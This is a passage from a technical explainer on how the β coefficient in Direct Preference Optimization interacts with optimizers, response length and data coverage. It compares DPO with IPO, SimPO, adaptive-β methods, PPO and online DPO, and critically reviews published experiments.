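| 0.1 | 29 nats | 0.05 | 22 nats | 22 nats |
| 0.5 | 5.9 nats | 0.25 | 11 nats | 7.7 nats |

The last two columns use the simplified two-response model, in which e^m + m − 1 = β²t. In the fourth column, t is 1,000. For the fifth, the learning rate is chosen so that the two columns agree at β = 0.1.

Under plain gradient descent, the middle value of β moves the policy furthest. At β = 0.01, the policy must move 294 nats to reach the 95% mark, but the steps are so small that it barely moves. At β = 0.5, the policy passes the 95% mark, after which the pair weight is small and progress slows. Reaching 95% takes 2,500 times as long at 0.01 as at 0.5, because the distance is 50 times as great and the initial slope is one-fiftieth as steep. Without the factor β in the gradient, a smaller β always moves the policy further.

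### A sweep with plain gradient descent

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) reports the same hump in a real model. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA adapters on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, holding the learning rate at 0.0002 and varying β. The optimizer was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. At the first logged step, the average gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%, as the formula requires. The table shows selected results on validation pairs. Most rows average two to five random seeds, and the last row is a single run.

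| β | Mean Δ | Mean margin, βΔ | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 nats | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 nats | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 152 nats | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 nats | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 nats | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 12 nats | 3.7 | 0.01 |

Between 0.0005 and 0.0025, raising β moved the policy away from the reference model. Above 0.003, raising it further kept the policy closer.

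Kruzhilov explains the hump with a threshold. He assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope of its loss, βσ(−βΔ), falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for the combined effect of noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the slope is under the tolerance from the start and the policy never changes. Kruzhilov calls this region the dead zone. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ, and from the position of this peak he estimates that τ is about 0.0006 in these runs.

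The formula describes the shape better than the details. It puts β = 0.001 inside the dead zone, yet the policy there moved further from the reference model, in KL divergence, than it did at β = 0.02. It also predicts a gap of about 460 nats at the peak, three times the measured average, so Kruzhilov fits a separate scale factor. He estimated τ from the same sweep he compares with the formula, so the good fit only checks consistency. Nor does a hump require a threshold, because a run of limited length also produces a hump.

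### How Adam changes this

Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight in the network, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the update is roughly

learning rate × β·a / (β·b + 10⁻⁸)

Here a is the averaged gradient without its factor β, and b is the corresponding root-mean-square value. Doubling β doubles both the numerator and the first term of the denominator, so β cancels. The constant 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero, matters only when the gradients are tiny.

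Kruzhilov calculates that the constant halves the update when β·b equals 10⁻⁸. At the start of training, this threshold for β was about 0.000011 for Mamba-2 2.7B on Anthropic's dialogues and 0.00000065 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. Both thresholds fell by a factor of at least ten as the gradients grew. A β of 0.01 is about 900 times the higher starting threshold. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B barely changed when β was 0.000001 or less, but it learned normally at 0.001.

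With Adam and an ordinary β, then, β affects training only through the logistic function. With a smaller β, the margins take longer to saturate, so the policy tends to move further, as in the β sweep by Liu and colleagues. With SGD, a developer who halves β also has to double the learning rate to keep the first steps the same size.

This explains why published descriptions of β disagree. Lambert writes that β explicitly sets the KL distance from the reference model. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure to move away from the reference model. Pollanen's description fits the left side of Kruzhilov's hump, where larger steps matter most. It fits Pollanen's own runs less well, because they used AdamW with β at 0.0005 or above, and the step size should hardly depend on β under those conditions.

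Lambert has the usual direction right, but β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence, not the divergence itself. In the invented three-response example from the derivation, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.32 nats from the reference model. If the rewards were 0, 2 and 4, the optimal divergence at the same β would be 0.92 nats, because a larger potential gain in reward justifies a larger total penalty.

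Kruzhilov also notes that preference pairs alone cannot separate the KL coefficient from the noise in annotators' choices. If the RLHF objective has a KL coefficient λ, and s measures that noise on the reward scale, then the coefficient in the DPO loss is β = λ/s. A KL coefficient of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 therefore gives the same loss as 0.2 with a noise scale of 2. The usual derivation fixes s at 1.

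### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A gap of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far. A developer who tries several values of β therefore cannot pick the best run by comparing losses.

To show this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SGD for six epochs (passes through the data), using four random seeds. One setting used a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The other doubled β and halved the learning rate. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the responses to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

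| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict score per prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The two validation losses were nearly identical, but the model with the smaller β had moved about three times as far from the reference model, and its answers were clearly worse. The same pattern appeared with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model and on HelpSteer3, where the divergences differed by a factor of about ten. But on Anthropic's dialogues, the losses differed by up to 0.03 during training. Matching the product of β and the learning rate makes similar losses likely but doesn't guarantee them.

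The proposed remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant:

L = (1/β) · [−log σ(βΔ) − log 2]

This normalised loss has the same minimum as DPO, but it starts at zero with a slope of 1/2 for every β. When two runs have the same margin, the one with the larger gap has the lower loss, so the two settings become distinguishable. In a three-epoch comparison that varied only β, the final training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02.

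Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the normalised loss trains better models. With SGD, it makes exactly the same updates as ordinary DPO if the developer multiplies the learning rate by β. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, ordinary DPO averaged 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and the normalised version averaged 55.5%, a difference that could easily be noise.

As β approaches zero, the normalised loss approaches −Δ/2. Every pair then has a constant weight of 1/2, so the loss matches the 2023 unlikelihood baseline up to a scale factor. In Kruzhilov's runs, training with this limit was less stable than with any positive β. This instability does not show in ordinary DPO under SGD, because the gradient goes to zero along with β.

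All of these runs used LoRA adapters on models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models or for training that updates every weight. A developer can avoid the comparison problem without changing the loss by measuring the KL divergence and the quality of generated text for each β.

### When a label is certain

Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO in 2023, pointed out that β sets a finite target for Δ only when annotators disagree. If 75% of them prefer the chosen response, the best margin is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or 1.10. Dividing by β gives a Δ of 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.2 nats at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in the RLHF objective.

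If everyone prefers the chosen response, the best modelled probability is 100%, which requires an infinite margin. Dividing that margin by β still gives infinity, so the ideal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever the value of β. The KL penalty no longer restrains the policy because the Bradley–Terry model can express certainty only as an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite penalty.

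This case is common, since most datasets record one judgment per pair. Even if 25% of people would have disagreed with that judgment, a network that can fit each pair separately is trained toward a preference probability of 100%. RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected, because its second stage uses the finite scores the reward model has learned, and the KL penalty can still counterbalance them.

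IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In terms of Δ, the original version is

L = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

which has a target of 5 nats at β = 0.1. (The form (m − 1)² given earlier is the same loss, apart from a constant factor, with β doubled.) The table compares the best gaps under the two losses at β = 0.1.

| Annotators who prefer the chosen response | Best Δ under DPO | Best Δ under IPO |
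|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11 nats | 2.5 nats |
| 95% | 29 nats | 4.5 nats |
| 100% | infinite | 5 nats |

The gap that minimizes IPO's loss grows in proportion to how far the preference is from an even split, so it stays finite even when the label is certain. β therefore still limits how far the model moves from the reference model, at least on the pairs in the dataset.

The squared loss also reverses the effect of β on the size of the first steps. Its initial slope has magnitude 1/β, so a smaller β makes those steps larger. At β = 0.1, the magnitude is 10 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO, so the same learning rate can have very different effects under SGD.

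IPO's finite target hasn't made it clearly better than DPO. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reproduces benchmark results from Meng and colleagues in which IPO scored 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with a Mistral chat model and DPO scored 26.8%. With Llama 3 8B, IPO scored 35.6% and DPO scored 40.3%. IPO did slightly better than DPO on MT-Bench with both models.

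DPO can work despite its infinite targets because training stops long before the policy reaches them. In the two-response model, the margin depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so lowering the learning rate restrains the policy in the same way as training for fewer epochs. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs, longer training moved the policy further from the reference model. At β = 0.01, the KL divergence was 0.47 nats per token after half an epoch. From the fourth epoch to the sixth, it rose from 0.71 to 0.81, while the validation loss improved by less than 0.001.

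### Why β depends on the length of responses

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so the effect of a given β depends on the length of the responses. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.05 nats and lowers that of each token in the rejected response by the same amount. The table shows the result at β = 0.1 when both responses have the same length.

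| Tokens per response | Δ | Margin | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 nats | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 20 nats | 2 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 200 nats | 20 | 0.000000002 |

The same change per token leaves the short pair almost at its initial weight but reduces the long pair's weight to nearly zero. β would have to be ten times smaller for the 2,000-token pair to have the same margin as the 200-token pair. A value that works for short chat answers may therefore be much too large for long chains of reasoning, and in a dataset with both, no single β gives them the same margin for the same change per token.

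Length normalisation divides each response's total by its number of tokens, as SimPO does. The margin then depends on the average change per token, which is 0.1 nats in all three rows. Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. SimPO uses a β of 2, compared with DPO's 0.1, but for two 200-token responses this multiplies the total log-probabilities by 2/200 = 0.01, similar to the values that worked best for DPO in the sweep by Liu and colleagues.

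Normalisation also changes how strongly the loss pushes on each token. A token in a 100-token response has ten times the coefficient of a token in a 1,000-token response, whereas ordinary DPO gives them equal coefficients. If the rejected response is 300 tokens long and the chosen one is 200, the loss pushes 1.5 times as hard on the chosen response's log-probability as on the rejected one's. This can reduce likelihood displacement when rejected responses are longer, and make it worse when they are shorter.

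If developers keep the reference model and also divide its log-probabilities by response length, the resulting loss no longer follows exactly from the derivation of DPO. The last term of the reward formula becomes β log Z(x)/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and it cancels only if the two responses are equally long. Developers therefore have to justify length-normalised DPO by its results.

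A β from a published recipe, such as the common choice of 0.1, is of little use unless you also know the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of the run. In Kruzhilov's experiments with Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the learning rate was 0.001 for SGD at β = 0.01, which is 2,000 times the 0.0000005 used for one set of AdamW runs. Lambert also advises that the best β depends on the model and the data.

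### Changing β during training

Some methods adjust β automatically. β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, assumes that the right value depends on the quality of the pair. According to Lee and colleagues, it uses a large implicit reward margin as a sign that one response is much better than the other and that the model can learn little from the pair, so it raises β to keep the update conservative. Wu and colleagues couldn't make this work for individual pairs, so β-DPO sets one value for each batch from a running average of the margins, which makes the result depend on the batch size.

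Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, chooses β separately for each pair. It compares the current policy with estimates of the policies that training with a slightly smaller or slightly larger β would have produced. If the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities grows steadily as β falls, the method uses the smaller value, β/(1 + ε), for that pair. If the difference grows steadily as β rises, it uses β/(1 − ε). Otherwise it leaves β unchanged. After each step, the batch's average β becomes the new starting point.

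The software doesn't have to train the two extra policies. The closed-form optimum makes it possible to approximate them by combining the next-token scores of the policy and the reference model:

- smaller β: (1 + ε) × policy scores − ε × reference scores
- larger β: (1 − ε) × policy scores + ε × reference scores

DPO computes these scores anyway, so the method needs no additional forward passes. However, it needs the reference model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, storing them in advance would take 64 million numbers for a 500-token response, whereas ordinary DPO stores one number per response.

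For complete responses, a policy that is optimal at β/λ has a log-probability difference of −c + λΔ, where c is the reference model's preference for the rejected response. Lowering β means raising λ, which increases the difference exactly when Δ is positive, that is, when the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. ε-DPO therefore lowers β for these pairs and raises it for the others, apart from corrections that arise because the method works token by token. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that pairs that called for a larger β had smaller average margins.

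β-DPO and ε-DPO thus move β in opposite directions as margins grow. Both nevertheless report improvements over DPO, as the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct show.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO, hard | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
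| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gaps. On a Mistral chat model, ε-DPO again had the best length-corrected score, at 35.6%, but it scored lower than SimPO on Arena-Hard, 17.2% to 21.0%.

The gains may also depend less on adjusting β for each pair than the method's design suggests. With ε = 0.01, β changes by only about 1% for any pair in one step, but changes to the average β accumulate across steps. If the method lowers β for 70% of pairs and raises it for the other 30%, the average falls from 0.1 to about 0.02 in 400 steps, so much of the benefit could come from lowering β over the run. Running DPO with the same declining β for every pair would test this.

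In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Anthropic's dialogues at four values of β and scored the responses with a small ranking model. The best ε-DPO result was better than the best DPO result. TR-DPO moved further from the reference model than either method and did worse than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. Gorbatovski and colleagues had reported a more favorable result for TR-DPO.

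### Does a small change in β cause abrupt changes in ability?

Pollanen argues that a model's abilities can change sharply within a narrow range of β. He trained Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, starting from the base model each time. Every run trained LoRA adapters on only 800 preference pairs, in 200 steps of four pairs, with a learning rate of 0.00005. He then tested the models with 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. A probe's score is the log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so it is positive when the model favors the correct answer.

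Mistral's average logic score was positive at only three values of β in the main series of runs.

| β | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic score | −0.65 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.38 |

The step-to-step fluctuation of the training margin also dropped by 37% between β = 0.008 and β = 0.009. Qwen's scores changed smoothly with β, and Llama's logic score had no such positive band. Pollanen compares the pattern in Mistral to a phase transition in physics.

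The evidence for a sudden change in logical ability is weak. The score averages only three probes. One was positive at every β, another was never positive, and the third was positive only at β = 0.001, where the average was lowest. So no probe switched from the wrong answer to the right one between 0.006 and 0.015. The average crossed zero because one large positive score and two negative ones nearly cancelled.

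The main series also used a single random seed. Across five seeds at β = 0.006, Mistral's logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, comparable to the changes around zero in the table. Its score for resisting false claims varied even more. At β = 0.01, the single run scored +1.25 on these probes, but five seeds averaged −0.75. Pollanen warns that single runs are unreliable in this range and recommends at least three seeds.

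Pollanen's warning about choosing β by the training margin is better supported. Across the 13 Llama runs, higher margins tended to go with lower logic scores (correlation −0.91). Mistral's correlation was +0.27, so the relationship isn't general, but the Llama result is enough to make the margin unsafe as the only criterion. Pollanen also reports that Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02 while its logic score was "strongly negative". That score was −0.02, practically zero.

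Pollanen's last experiment tests whether raising β temporarily does lasting damage. Five Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and five others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The average logic score was +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, and the formatting scores were −0.76 and −1.02. For the difference in logic, a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.032, and a test with weaker assumptions gives 0.0625. But the second group trained for twice as long, which alone could have lowered the scores. A third group with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the two explanations.

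## What is lost by training on fixed pairs

The DPO loss has no term for text outside the preference pairs, so it can stay the same while the policy drifts towards responses that nobody has rated.

### One comparison among three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Annotators compared only a and b, and 80% of them preferred a. With β = 1, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or 1.39. Since the reference model gives a and b equal probabilities, any policy that makes a four times as likely as b reaches this minimum.

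| Policy | a | b | c | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c keeps its probability | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 nats |
| Almost everything goes to c | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.35 nats |
| Each response has its own logit | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 nats |
| The responses share one feature | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.48 nats |

All four policies have an expected loss of 0.500. The RLHF objective would distinguish between them, because each is optimal only for a particular reward of c. The first policy is optimal if c's reward is 0.47 points below a's, and the second if it is 3.9 points above, but the data contain no information about c's reward.

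The model's final policy depends on the path training takes. In the third row, gradient descent adjusts a separate logit for each response and doesn't change c's, so c loses only a little probability. In the fourth row, the network has a single adjustable weight, on a feature such as the number of headings, which is 0 for b, 1 for a and 2 for c. Raising that weight to favor a over b favors c even more.

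Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that if a policy minimises the expected loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor, spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way, and get another policy that minimises it. The second row of the table comes from applying a factor of 1/16 to the first.

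They also prove that one gradient step makes a response more likely if it beats its opponents in the data more often than the model predicts, and that a response that never appears in the data keeps its probability. The second result requires each response's log-ratio to have its own parameter, which isn't quite possible because probabilities must add up to one. In their test, a step on a single pair barely changed the probabilities of most other responses, but it made a response similar in meaning to the chosen one noticeably more likely.

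Conflicting labels also leave the policy free to move probability to responses outside the pair. If one annotator prefers a and another prefers b, a policy that splits all its probability between them can have the same loss as one that puts almost all of it on a third response c, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

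### Coverage

A reward model learns from the same pairs, so its reward for c is also a guess. RLHF then applies the KL penalty to text that the policy itself writes, which limits the damage from a bad guess. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this difference in a theorem about coverage, which is how well the data distribution covers the responses that a trained policy might write. The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs.

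*Global coverage* requires a constant C such that no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. Under this condition, if DPO's implicit rewards have a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C√ε. *Local coverage* requires such a constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is enough for RLHF, because the optimal policy stays within 2R/β nats of the reference model when the reward model's scores lie between −R and R.

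DPO has no such limit. Suppose the reference model can write only the responses a and b, and at β = 1 the implicit reward of each is 0.01 too low. The policy's probabilities for a and b then add up to 0.99. The remaining 1% goes to c, which the reference model would never write, so the KL divergence is infinite.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference probability of c were 10⁻²⁰, the 1% would add about 0.4 nats to the divergence. But C would then be so large that DPO's guarantee would be useless. In the earlier worked example, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability of −40, so a policy that always wrote that response would make it 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as the reference model does.

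The guarantee for RLHF may not be very useful either. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 100 nats, and Song and colleagues note that the constant for local coverage can grow exponentially with the divergence. They show that RLHF needs a weaker assumption than DPO, but a given dataset may not satisfy either assumption.

The data also doesn't always need to cover whole responses. Under a linear reward, a response can be missing from the data as long as the pairs vary along the features that make it good. To measure this kind of coverage, Zhou and colleagues take each direction in feature space and divide how much the target policy's responses differ from a baseline's by how much two responses from the SFT model differ. The largest of these ratios is the *relative condition number*. Their bound for a cautious version of RLHF grows with the square root of this number, so raising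 it from 1 to 100 makes the bound ten times as large.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty on generated text would help DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and estimates the penalty from unlabeled responses that the policy generates during training. In the three-response example, the penalty would differ between the first two policies, whose divergences are 0.15 and 1.35 nats.

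They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds per setting, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Both methods used the same labels, so the improvement comes from the penalty on fresh text. The improvement is small compared with the standard deviation of about 2.5 points for the smaller model. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 28.4%, though these runs trained only the last four layers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still has higher win rates on the summaries.

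### When the network cannot represent the best policy

Full coverage doesn't guarantee a good result, because the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study what happens when no setting of the weights gives implicit rewards that match the true ones.

With unlimited data, DPO minimises

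Σ n · KL(true preference probability ‖ modelled preference probability)

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses and n is how often each pair appears. If the network can match every true probability, all the terms are zero at the optimum and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the network has to fit some pairs badly, and the counts decide which.

In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one weight, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^{−θ} and 1. It can raise the second response above the third only by pushing the first below the third, so it can't reproduce the order of the rewards. The table gives the results for β = 1 under different pair counts.

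| Pairs in the data | θ | Policy | Average reward | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all first against third | 1.0 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Almost all first against second | −0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| Almost all second against third | −2.0 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.0 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

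The reference model's average reward is 2. When comparisons between the first and third responses dominate, DPO fits them perfectly but produces a model worse than the reference, and the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%. This happens even with correct labels, unlimited pairs and exact minimisation of the loss. RLHF doesn't have this problem if its reward model is accurate, because it weights responses by how often the policy writes them.

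Gopalan and colleagues present the example as evidence that global coverage is not sufficient, since the reference model covers all three responses. The example doesn't contradict the bound by Song and colleagues, because that bound assumes the implicit rewards are accurate on the data, and here they can't be.

To correct this, AuxDPO adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of every response in the training set. Without a constraint, these numbers could fit the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore keeps the sum of δ · ∇log π_ref over the dataset close to zero. Near the reference model, adjustments that satisfy this condition are the ones that don't change which policy RLHF would choose.

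In the example, the condition forces the first two responses to have the same δ. Subtracting 1 from all the true rewards leaves 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can represent these as implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus δ values of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. It then fits every comparison exactly, so the counts no longer matter, and θ = −0.5/β favors the best response.

The theory holds only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model, but developers commonly set β to 0.1 or less. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050, close to the RLHF optimum of −0.053. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives −0.5, while the optimum is −1.0.

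In a test on real models, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained directly on MMLU-Pro questions, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO's gains over DPO are large, but they don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower accuracy. A network with billions of weights can fit tens of thousands of pairs individually, so the conflict between pairs may be weak in practice. AuxDPO's adjustments may also help by compensating for mislabeled pairs.

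### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how RLHF goes wrong when it optimizes an imperfect reward for too long. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained a second reward model on its labels. As they optimized against the second model, the gold model's score could eventually fall.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, after one pass through the data and at four points during it.

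The win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, both across values of β and within individual training runs. At the smaller values of β, most 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The smallest model moved furthest and declined almost immediately. Models trained with IPO declined less than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

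Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

quality = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL

The constants a and b are fitted, and the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

In DPO and SLiC training, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a good indicator of the win rate. As the log-probability of the chosen responses fell, the win rate of the model's summaries rose at first, then declined as the log-probability fell further.

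Some of the decline probably came from models extrapolating simple features, such as length, beyond the data. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of generated summaries on their length, and length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones. Adding a length correction to the loss didn't prevent over-optimisation. The models were small by current standards, although the pattern also appeared with Gemma 2 2B and on Anthropic's dialogues.

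### Comparisons with PPO

The 2023 experiments favored DPO over PPO. In 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully and reached the opposite conclusion in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (A different team studied how margins grow.) On Anthropic's dialogues with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

Their experiments on safety show how much DPO's results depend on the data. The dataset, SafeRLHF, labels each response in a pair as safe or unsafe and records which is more helpful. They treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Helpfulness scores are relative to a model the dataset's creators had released.

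| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
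| DPO on the model's own responses, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after the additional SFT | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Every DPO row uses the same loss, but bringing the starting model closer to the data and removing pairs raised the safety rate by 40 points. The last filter also removed all the helpfulness pairs, so the helpfulness score fell. In the repeated rounds, the latest model wrote new responses, a reward model labeled them, and the latest model became the reference for the next round. These rounds matched PPO on safety but stayed far behind on helpfulness. The experiment doesn't show whether PPO's lead came from its loss or from more frequent sampling.

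The gap was wider on programming problems, where test cases determine whether a program is correct. The table shows results for Code Llama 34B. On APPS, the model had five attempts per problem. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | – | – | 0.0% |
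| DPO in repeated rounds | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass over correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset, the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets and solved no problems. Repeated rounds didn't fix this. On APPS, though, the model didn't generate all the pairs used in these rounds. When none of its five attempts was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so the model was still trained on text from another source for the problems where it was weakest.

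PPO's lead depended heavily on tuning. With a small batch and no normalisation of the advantages, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the rate of the SFT model it started from. Using a larger batch, normalising the advantages and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised this to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the tuned PPO did slightly worse than SFT.

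According to Song and colleagues, Tang's team repeatedly found in a 2024 study that online methods outperformed offline ones. The team tested a range of explanations and concluded that a high-quality policy requires on-policy sampling. Song and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tajwar and colleagues in which on-policy sampling and losses that contrast two responses each helped on its own.

### The same loss with fresh pairs

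DPO can also be done online. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or an answer checker picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on the new pair with the DPO loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a separate copy of the model to write the responses and updated that copy every s training steps, for different values of s. With s = 1, training is fully online. Offline DPO never updates the copy, so its pairs come from the starting model.

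They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored responses to 1,000 user prompts, and the best and worst formed the pair. The table includes GRPO for comparison. GPT-4o judged the chat results. (The headings over the paper's chat results appear to be out of order, so the table follows the order that matches its other results.)

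| Method | s | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

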